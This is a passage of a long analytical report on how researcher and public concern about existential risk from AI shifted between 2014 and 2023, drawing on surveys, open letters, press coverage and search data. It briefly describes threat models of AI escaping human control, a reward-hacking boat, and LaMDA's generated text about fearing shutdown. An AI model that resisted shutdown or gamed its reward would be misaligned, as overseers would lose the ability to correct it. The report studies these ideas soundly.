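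Ahmed and colleagues also attribute the mainstreaming of these ideas not just to ChatGPT but to a large amount of funding in 2022 from the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Its grants may have left organisations better prepared to speak when reporters called, but they are a poor explanation for a change in public opinion that began only after the money stopped.

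### What language models changed

Language models first changed the kind of system that safety researchers expected dangerous AI to be. *Concrete Problems* focused on agents that learn from reward and act in the world, and described systems that only give recommendations to people as ones that "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Many of them expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with additions that let it act on its own.

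Systems that only produce text have proved less safe than once assumed. A chatbot can help a fraudster or mislead a vulnerable person without controlling any machinery, and developers have since connected language models to browsers, email and other software, so the text they produce can now trigger actions.

Early researchers hoped that neural networks trained by backpropagation would be intelligent, and Yudkowsky's 2006 draft compared this hope to alchemy. Developers now train language models by backpropagation, so the comparison was a wrong guess about which methods would work. But the same passage comes uncomfortably close to describing the danger in language models. It lays out a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms, combine them into a system they don't deeply understand, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly.

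The third step of the argument has changed the most. In the older examples, a machine receives a goal in a few words or a formula and carries it out literally. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people want, and if someone asks it how to clean an office, its answer will probably mention the vase. It also starts with no written goal beyond predicting text. There is therefore less reason now to fear that a powerful AI would misunderstand its instructions. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2001, when he suggested that an AI that fully understood human judgements about friendliness might need no design compromises.

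But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. The boat went to the lagoon because of its reward, and a better grasp of English would not have stopped it. Developers still use reward in the later stages of training language models. One remedy that OpenAI proposed for the boat, having people evaluate the agent's behaviour, developed into the human feedback that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Safety research thus helped produce the chatbot that later brought AI to wide public attention.

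Language models also changed where safety research is done and how fast. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a university lab could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips. Companies now own the leading models, and access to those models draws safety researchers to the companies. Expected timelines have also shortened, which leaves less time for slow academic review, a practice the field never fully adopted.

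The older picture of the danger persists in academic work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for the assumptions behind scenarios of existential risk from AI. They describe a literature that still treats AI as a potentially autonomous agent that seeks power and seizes control of critical infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. They consider it highly contested whether AI could ever escape human control.

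## How AI researchers' opinions moved from 2016 to 2023

Most of the leading AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has asked authors at the top machine-learning conferences largely the same questions. Their support for more safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2022 but hardly rose after that. Their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task barely changed before ChatGPT, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year.

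### Three rounds of the same survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey round, which surveyed authors from two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. For the second round, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Grace's team contacted about 4,300 authors from the same conferences. For the third, they contacted around 20,000 authors from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares all three rounds.

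| Surveys of AI researchers | 2016 | 12 June – 3 August 2022 | 5–24 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Probability of an extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
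| Even chance of machines beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

To give the probabilities, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

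The 2022 survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have caused any change seen in that survey. Earlier language models could have, since GPT-3 was already two years old.

### What moved before ChatGPT

The share of researchers wanting more priority for safety research rose 21 points from 2016 to 2023, with 19 of those points coming by 2022. Only some respondents saw this question (167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022), but the textbook margin of error for the change between those years is about 9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The 2 points added by 2023 could easily be chance. Opinion was also stronger by 2022, as the share answering "much more" rose from 14% to 33% while the share answering "more" stayed at 35%.

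This doesn't show that a fifth of the field had come to fear extinction. Only one of the question's four examples of safety research was about existential risk. The others were making algorithms easier to interpret, formally verifying AI systems, and researching policies for spreading AI's benefits. A researcher with no interest in human extinction could want more work on all three.

The median probability that respondents gave to the worst outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%, which can happen when a minority becomes far more pessimistic and the typical respondent doesn't. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) described the new group of respondents who gave very high odds of disaster as the most notable change since 2016. At the other extreme, a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the probability at zero.

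There is a little evidence that earlier language models caused these changes. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same kind of researchers in 2019, the median probability of an extremely good outcome was still 20%, and that of an extremely bad one was only 2%. If those answers are comparable with Grace's, researchers became less optimistic between 2019 and 2022, the period in which GPT-3 appeared. However, AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, and Grace's surveys show that small changes in wording can change the answers a great deal.

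The forecasts suggest that GPT-3 did not astonish AI researchers. If it had, they should have brought forward the date at which they expected machines to overtake people, as they later did in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, that date moved by only one year, and the expected date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later. Most forecasts for individual tasks also moved later, though some of that shift is automatic, since nobody can forecast that a task will become feasible in a year that has already passed. The share of researchers who gave the idea of an intelligence explosion at least about an even chance of being broadly right rose only slightly, from 51% in 2016 to 54% in 2022.

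Researchers became more supportive of safety work without expecting powerful AI much sooner. Argument and the growth of the AI safety field seem to explain this better than shock at new AI systems does. Language models probably contributed something, but the surveys cannot show how much.

### What moved after ChatGPT

In the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, the expected date for machines that beat people at every task moved up from 2060 to 2047. The change is statistically significant even among people who answered the question in one fixed format. Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less, by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved later. Still, the shift from 2060 to 2047 is what one would expect if the new chatbots had impressed AI researchers.

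AI researchers did not become more afraid, at least on average. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell back to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, a drop about twice the margin of error. The addition of four publication venues to the survey is unlikely to explain the drop, because researchers from those venues had similar opinions to the rest. The mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, so respondents seem to have moved towards less extreme expectations. In the same period, the share of Britons who put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction more than doubled.

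In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, down from 59% in 2022. Also in 2023, 35% said they would feel most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, while 39% said faster.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025. Other evidence suggests that researchers have grown more worried since. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more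 than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Neither the interviews nor the survey used Grace's questions, so they don't extend her series. If researchers' opinions did shift that far, most of the shift came well after the public's.

### Who replied

About five in six of the researchers Grace's team contacted did not answer. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of one of Grace's extinction questions before the event. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

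Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys tend to attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also objected that Grace's team had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have answered differently. Other critics pointed to the survey's funding from backers connected with effective altruism.

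In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents with no stake in the matter, who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. On the funders, she says that money for this work was easy to find and that much of it went to paying respondents, to reduce bias in who took part.

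That is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a few respondents can move. If one respondent in twenty answers 90% instead of 5%, the mean rises by more than 4 points, nearly all of the increase between 2016 and 2022. A slightly different mix of volunteers in 2022 could therefore have produced both the rise in the mean and its later fall.

The rise in support for safety research is much sturdier. About 10% of respondents in 2023 said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Suppose all of them wanted more safety research, and leave them all out. Support among the rest is still

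(70 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 67%

which is far above the 49% of 2016, with nobody removed from that year's sample.

### How the questions were worded

Newspapers reported that researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. That was the median, so half of them gave 5% or less. The mean was 16.2% on the most general of three extinction questions, which asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Five people answering 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce the same median and mean, though neither number describes what most of them think.

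The mean on this question was also well above the 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome in the same survey, although extinction would itself be extremely bad. One likely reason is that the "extremely bad" question made people divide 100% among five possible outcomes, while this one asked only about disaster. The gap between the two wordings is wider than any change in the mean between surveys. When Grace's team asked specifically about extinction caused by humans losing control of AI, the median doubled to 10%, even though AI could cause extinction in other ways too. Ordinary Americans had made much the same mistake in YouGov's polls.

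Forecasts of dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. People who named the year by which machines would have an even chance of beating humans at every task put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the headline dates depend on how analysts choose to turn each person's answers into a curve and combine the curves.

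Grace accepts most of this and says the forecasts are unreliable as predictions. She also concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of severe disempowerment, and few of literal extinction. But these problems affect the results of any one survey much more than the changes between surveys, because the questions compared here kept nearly the same wording.

AI researchers seem much less worried about extinction when asked an open question. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. (This appears to be the survey whose response rate Grace puts at 4%, so its respondents may also be unrepresentative.) The two results are compatible, because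 someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In Grace's 2022 survey, 58% thought that Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

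Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous AI researchers, became more worried about AI in 2023, and both named language models as the reason. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The average researcher did not become more worried that year.

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and told the New York Times that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He soon suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He explained to MIT Technology Review that a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. He thought the method that trains neural networks might therefore be better at learning than the brain is. He also pointed out that developers can run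 many identical copies of a digital model, let each learn from different data, and combine the changes so that every copy gains what any of them learned, while people can share what they know only slowly, by talking and writing.

Hinton's reasons did not depend on ChatGPT being released as a product. He also cited the ability of PaLM, a language model Google announced in April 2022, to explain why a joke was funny. He would have seen what PaLM could do whether or not OpenAI had released a chatbot to the public. His account is therefore strong evidence that language models changed an expert's mind, but much weaker evidence about the effect of ChatGPT.

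Bengio gave ChatGPT a larger role in his change of view. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He said that he and these others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or a couple of decades.

Both men mainly revised their estimates of when such machines would arrive. The argument that a capable machine might resist control was years old, but it became urgent for them once the machine seemed close. In the survey, most of their colleagues also moved their dates earlier, but they did not become more pessimistic about the result.

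### Researchers who were not persuaded

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same Turing Award and then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of an AI takeover were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that a model trained only on text understands little of the physical world and cannot really plan, so it is not close to human intelligence. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which people have because they evolved as social animals. His first reason has weakened as language models have improved. His second leaves part of the opposing argument unanswered, because that argument needs only a machine with a goal, not one that wishes to dominate. LeCun replies that engineers can design the goals and the limits on them, and will do so gradually, as they did with aircraft.

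Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that several of them assumed machines able to outperform people at everything will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the question about good and bad outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which made no such assumption and had median answers of 5% or 10%. He also complained more broadly that few respondents had carefully analyzed the risk and that nobody asked them to justify their numbers, which is harder to answer.

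### An old survey in new headlines

Many readers learned of the 2022 survey only after ChatGPT's release that November, although AI Impacts had published the results in August. AI Impacts' list of notable citations of the survey, last updated in May 2023, contains one academic paper from 2022 and nine press articles and interviews from 2023, five of them in the New York Times. The first survey, however, had drawn press attention years before ChatGPT. AI Impacts says it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

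## How public warnings reached the news, 2014 to 2023

The fear that AI could end humanity became mainstream news in 2014, when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk began repeating what a few specialists had written. Large language models did not prompt those warnings. Many of the same people issued the warnings of 2023, this time prompted by language models, and governments responded.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

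*Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp thriller about superhuman AI that was in cinemas in the spring of 2014, prompted the first of these warnings. Hawking wrote an opinion piece about the film with Stuart Russell and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, they urged readers not to dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction and repeated I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that keep improving their own design. They named four non-profit institutes as almost the only places doing serious research on the danger. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark already advised one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge (Moss, 2014), so Hawking already had ties to people studying the risk.

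Elon Musk drew his warning about AI from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In early August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Users shared and favourited the tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Business Insider and Tech Times mentioned Bostrom's institute and CSER within days, according to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014).

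That October, an audience member at an aerospace conference at MIT asked Musk about AI. He replied that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that governments might need to oversee it (Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014)). He also compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and editors used the comparison in their headline. Kedmey (2014) reported the remark for Time in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, and Fortune reprinted the story.

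Hawking's best-known warning, in December 2014, did involve a language model of a sort. The BBC had asked him about his new communication system, whose software learned from his past writing and suggested his next word, much as a phone keyboard does (The Conversation). GPT-2 and its successors also predict the next word, on a far larger scale. But Hawking called the primitive AI of the day very useful. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he feared a machine that could redesign itself ever faster and leave slowly evolving humans behind, the same argument Good had made.

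Ingham and Mollard's (2014) report on the Hawking interview for the news agency AFP opened with HAL 9000 and the Terminator and described the dark view of AI as never far from the surface. Hawking's standing made an idea long familiar from films credible enough to report as news.

Bill Gates also warned about AI on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him during a question-and-answer session how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be positive if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned (Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*). The Week's *Bill Gates* reported that Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Gates's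 company, Microsoft, had played down the risk only days before.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people these remarks reached, but outlets well beyond the technology press carried them, including the BBC, Time and a news agency. Musk at MIT and Gates on Reddit were answering questions from the public, so some people were already curious about the subject.

### The open letter of January 2015

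The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a private conference with CSER and then published an open letter. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference (CRASSH). Just over 70 people had signed the letter when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January. Three days later, University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds of signatures and described the institute as a volunteer organisation. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AI Magazine reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and eventually more than 8,000.

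The text is mild. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. They listed speech recognition, machine translation, question answering and self-driving cars as recent successes, but did not mention language models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* was easy to sign because it was mild. Its signatories include Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, who headed the chipmaker Nvidia. Signing it was therefore poor evidence that someone feared for humanity.

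The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists 15 outlets that covered the letter. About half were technology, science or trade publications, and the rest were general or business news outlets, including the BBC, the Financial Times and the Telegraph. Musk gave the institute $10 million the same month.

### How mainstream researchers answered

The second and third people to sign were Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Horvitz, who had co-chaired its Asilomar panel. Later that year, in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), they observed that most of the prominent people raising the alarm came from outside computer science. They thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what researchers knew about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. For some problems, the work grows so fast with the problem's size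 that even a very clever program soon runs out of time, and designing a better mind might be one of them. But they allowed that a system that redesigned itself could make significant jumps in ability.

They also warned that a fairly simple program, not just a superintelligent one, could do great harm if people gave it control of weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules and then failed to supervise it.

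Dietterich and Horvitz wanted their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer problems:

- programming errors in AI software
- cyberattacks, including ones that tamper with the data a system learns from
- systems that carry out instructions too literally
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot
- the effects of automation on jobs and inequality

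Their example of literal obedience was a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles an hour because someone told it to get to the airport as quickly as possible. They saw many of the superintelligence scenarios as variations on this problem. So they accepted the specialists' point that people specify goals badly, but doubted that this would produce an unstoppable machine. They still called for deeper study of how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far off.

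That position is more careful than either "AI will end mankind" or "there is nothing to worry about", and harder to put in a headline. It appeared in a magazine for computing professionals nine months after the letter.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo learned with neural networks and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that also sent OpenAI's boat in circles. It was not a language model, and no warning accompanied its win. In its summary of the match, Google said AI with the full range of human abilities was still a long way off.

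The match had by far the largest audience of any event in this period before ChatGPT. Three South Korean television networks showed the last game live, and the match pushed North Korean threats out of the headlines (The Jakarta Post (2016)). Google estimated that 60 million people in China watched the first game. It put the total live audience at 280 million, according to a newsletter for Go players (Power (2016)). That total adds up the audiences of all five games, an average of 56 million each, so a person who watched every game is counted five times. Both estimates also come from the company that built the program.

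Some people did find the match frightening. The 22 people interviewed for *Us vs. Them* (2017) talked about AlphaGo as if it were comparable to a human, and feared that it might become a threat to their existence. The sample is too small to show how common that fear was. Most of the viewers were in East Asia, and Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as harmless. In the West, the match made the front page of the New York Times, but few people there play Go, and many readers may have put it in the same category as chess.

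Monmouth's first poll began two months after Gates's remarks, and YouGov's British series began six months after AlphaGo's victory. If the warnings of 2014 and 2015 frightened people, the first results already included most of the effect. The warnings could help explain why so many Americans were already worried in 2015, but they do not easily explain why more were worried in 2023. In Britain, after two years of news coverage of Hawking and Musk, only 5% of people put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction.

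### Musk and the governors

Musk repeated his warning to US state governors at a National Governors Association meeting in July 2017. When Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk said they would do everything better than people. He also called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and wanted it regulated before a disaster, because he thought acting afterwards would be too late (KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*). He based this on having seen the most advanced AI himself (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). The AI he had seen did not include GPT-2, which came out nineteen months later.

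National Public Radio covered the speech, so it reached a general audience. John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, said afterwards that you could have heard a pin drop. Other governors questioned how anyone could regulate a technology still in development, and Musk suggested that the government start by finding out what researchers were doing. The federal government did not go on to create the kind of regulator he wanted.

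Musk also predicted that people would be extremely afraid once they became aware of AI. But in Monmouth's polls, Americans who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little.

Unlike the earlier warnings, this one came during the early rise in British support for an AI contingency plan. Hawking, too, kept giving warnings until his death in 2018. These warnings may have contributed to the rise, but no poll was taken close enough to any of them to show an effect.

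### GPT-2, "too dangerous to release"

The first alarm of this kind about a language model came in February 2019, and OpenAI, the company that built the model, started it. Before announcing the model, GPT-2, OpenAI briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The stories all appeared on 14 February, and many of the headlines were about an AI too dangerous to release (The Next Web).

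OpenAI had listed fairly ordinary dangers: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Its representatives later said they were worried about text generators in general and did not know GPT-2 itself to be dangerous. Readers who saw only a headline could not distinguish OpenAI's concerns from Musk's warning about the end of civilisation.

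Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics who worked on language mostly reacted negatively. They thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that withholding it looked like a bid for publicity. One complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. LeCun joked that every new human being can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. According to CSET, people working on AI policy mostly approved of withholding the model, because they wanted researchers to start thinking about when publication is unsafe.

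OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months. The February version was 8% of the full size and the May version roughly a quarter (MIT Technology Review). A larger one followed in August and the full model in November. Several outsiders had meanwhile copied it in whole or in part, and one of them, Conor Leahy, decided not to publish his copy after talking to OpenAI.

The story spread somewhat beyond the technology press. The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, published it on its website as *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019). John Naughton was still discussing it in November in a Guardian column excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). OpenAI also discussed machine-written text in testimony to Congress that year. But there is no audience figure, and newspaper coverage of AI as a whole was declining from its 2018 peak.

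### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The next alarm came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who went public against the company's wishes. He had been testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, to see whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory replies, and he became convinced that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022 he sent Google's executives a document arguing this. They rejected it, and Google later put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June, and Google dismissed him in July.

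In one of the conversations Blake Lemoine made public, LaMDA produced sentences describing a deep fear of being switched off and likening that to death. Human writing includes many stories in which machines fear death, and a model trained on it can continue such a story without planning anything. Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI would resist being switched off was about systems that plan ahead, so the passage doesn't confirm it.

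Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who examined and rejected Lemoine's claim, had signed the 2015 letter. Days before the Post's article, he had written in the Economist that his exchanges with LaMDA increasingly felt like talking to something intelligent. Lemoine's claim was more extreme, but he was not alone in having that kind of experience with LaMDA.

Within two days the New York Times, the BBC and the Guardian had all covered Lemoine's story, so it spread beyond the technology press faster than news of GPT-2 had. It was also easier to follow, because it involved one man, one machine and an employer trying to keep him quiet. But Lemoine was mainly worried about how people treated LaMDA, and he wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Few readers could try the model and judge for themselves.

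Pew surveyed Americans in November 2021, before the episode, and in December 2022, after it, and found almost no change in their concern about AI. Any unease the episode caused had gone by the end of the year.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Techdirt's *2023*, a sceptical review of that year's alarm about AI, quotes Microsoft's technology chief as saying that the story became one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Unlike LaMDA, the Bing chatbot was a product that ordinary people were beginning to use.

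OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute dated its new open letter, which reached the newspapers at the end of the month. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might eventually replace humans. More than 1,000 people had signed when the story broke and more than 30,000 did so in the end. (The early count needs some caution, because pranksters added names. LeCun's was on the list for a while, though he had not signed.)

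Yudkowsky, who had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, thought a six-month pause was far too short. On 29 March he argued in Time that governments should shut down advanced AI development because otherwise everyone on Earth would die. The next day a Fox News reporter read that prediction at a White House briefing. People in the room laughed, and the press secretary pointed to the government's existing work on AI risks.

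No laboratory announced the pause that the letter had called for, but politicians took up the subject of AI. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law answered the letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist passages but called for a world summit on AI. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

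On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, founded in San Francisco in 2022, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at publication, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, eight years after he expressed concern about AI on Reddit.

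Sunak responded within days that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. In November, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising the potential for catastrophic harm.

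### What carried over from 2015

| | Letter, January 2015 | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Organiser founded | 2014 | 2014 | 2022 |
| Signatures when published | Over 70 | Over 1,000 | Over 350 |
| Request | More research on safe and useful AI | A pause of at least six months | Treat extinction as a global priority |
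| Names a language model | No | Yes, GPT-4 | No |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed | – | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis (DeepMind) | Signed | – | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Signed | – |
| Yann LeCun | Signed | – | – |

The organisation behind the March 2023 letter and much of the letter's argument predate GPT-2 by years. The warning that machines could outsmart people and escape human control had appeared in the Independent in May 2014, and Russell and Tegmark were still making that case in 2023.

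Some of the people who signed in both 2015 and 2023 had changed their views in between. Hinton and Bengio thought human-level AI was decades away when they signed in 2015, but language models had changed their minds by 2023. The requests also differed, since a scientist risks nothing by asking for research but can lose some reputation by endorsing a sentence about extinction. LeCun signed in 2015 and refused both of the later requests.

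Access to politicians changed more than anything else. In 2017 Elon Musk told US governors that AI put civilisation at risk, and little came of it. In 2023 an international summit took place about seven months after the first open letter. By then officials could try GPT-4, and the companies that made such systems were asking to meet them.

### What people searched for

Google reports only relative search volumes, so Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared searches for AI with searches for more familiar subjects. For most of the decade to 2022, people around the world searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Hawking, Musk and AlphaGo may each have caused a brief spike, but none of them kept searches above that level. Searches for AI then roughly tripled between the 2022 test release of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and February 2023, when they were about as common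 as searches for birds. American searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold in the first months after ChatGPT's launch.

Searches for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years. The growth began before ChatGPT, and Stewart could not tell by eye whether ChatGPT had made any difference. Even after this growth, the searches were only about as common as those for colonising the moon.

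Stewart's figures stop a month before the pause letter. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) followed searches for "AI extinction" past the letter, the statement and the Bletchley summit, and found that they remained extremely low throughout. Yet searches related to existential risk from AI did jump in the spring of 2023, before falling back. Both can be true because Google sets the highest point on each graph to 100. If a phrase goes from 10 searches a day to 100, its peak is 100 on a graph of its own but only 0.1 on a graph shared with a term that gets 100,000 searches a day.

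Search data gives little sign that the 2023 warnings about extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, as critics such as the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had feared. Search interest in algorithmic bias and in most of the best-known critics was at least as high during and after the spring of 2023 as before it.

Searches measure curiosity, and a person can worry about extinction without searching for it on Google. They are closer to a measure of salience than of concern, and here they are consistent with polls in which many people call extinction from AI likely but few rank AI among their main issues. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers were arguing for campaigns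 built on everyday harms, so the result suited them, but they also want action on extinction risk and had no reason to hope that warnings about it would fail.

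## How much of the 2023 rise can be put down to ChatGPT

ChatGPT probably caused most of the rise in American concern about AI in 2023, mainly through news coverage of it. Most people seem not to have tried it by then, and in a randomised experiment that summer, using it made people less afraid of AI. Experts' warnings probably also added to the concern, but it is hard to say how much, because language models prompted several of those warnings and helped draw attention to them.

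### What would separate the causes

The public release of ChatGPT, a sixfold rise in articles about AI and a series of expert warnings all came within six months. Each could have raised concern, so we can't separate their effects using only the totals in a poll. But they reached different people at different times. If trying ChatGPT frightened people, concern should have risen among users and hardly at all among everyone else. If news coverage raised concern, people who never used a chatbot should have become more concerned too. If the warnings did, concern should have jumped in the weeks after the March letter or the May statement, and fear of extinction should have risen more than general unease.

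The timing is evidence against the 30 May statement being the main cause in the United States, where much of the shift had happened by late April. It is not enough to separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the March letter, because the two reached the public about two weeks apart.

### People who used ChatGPT

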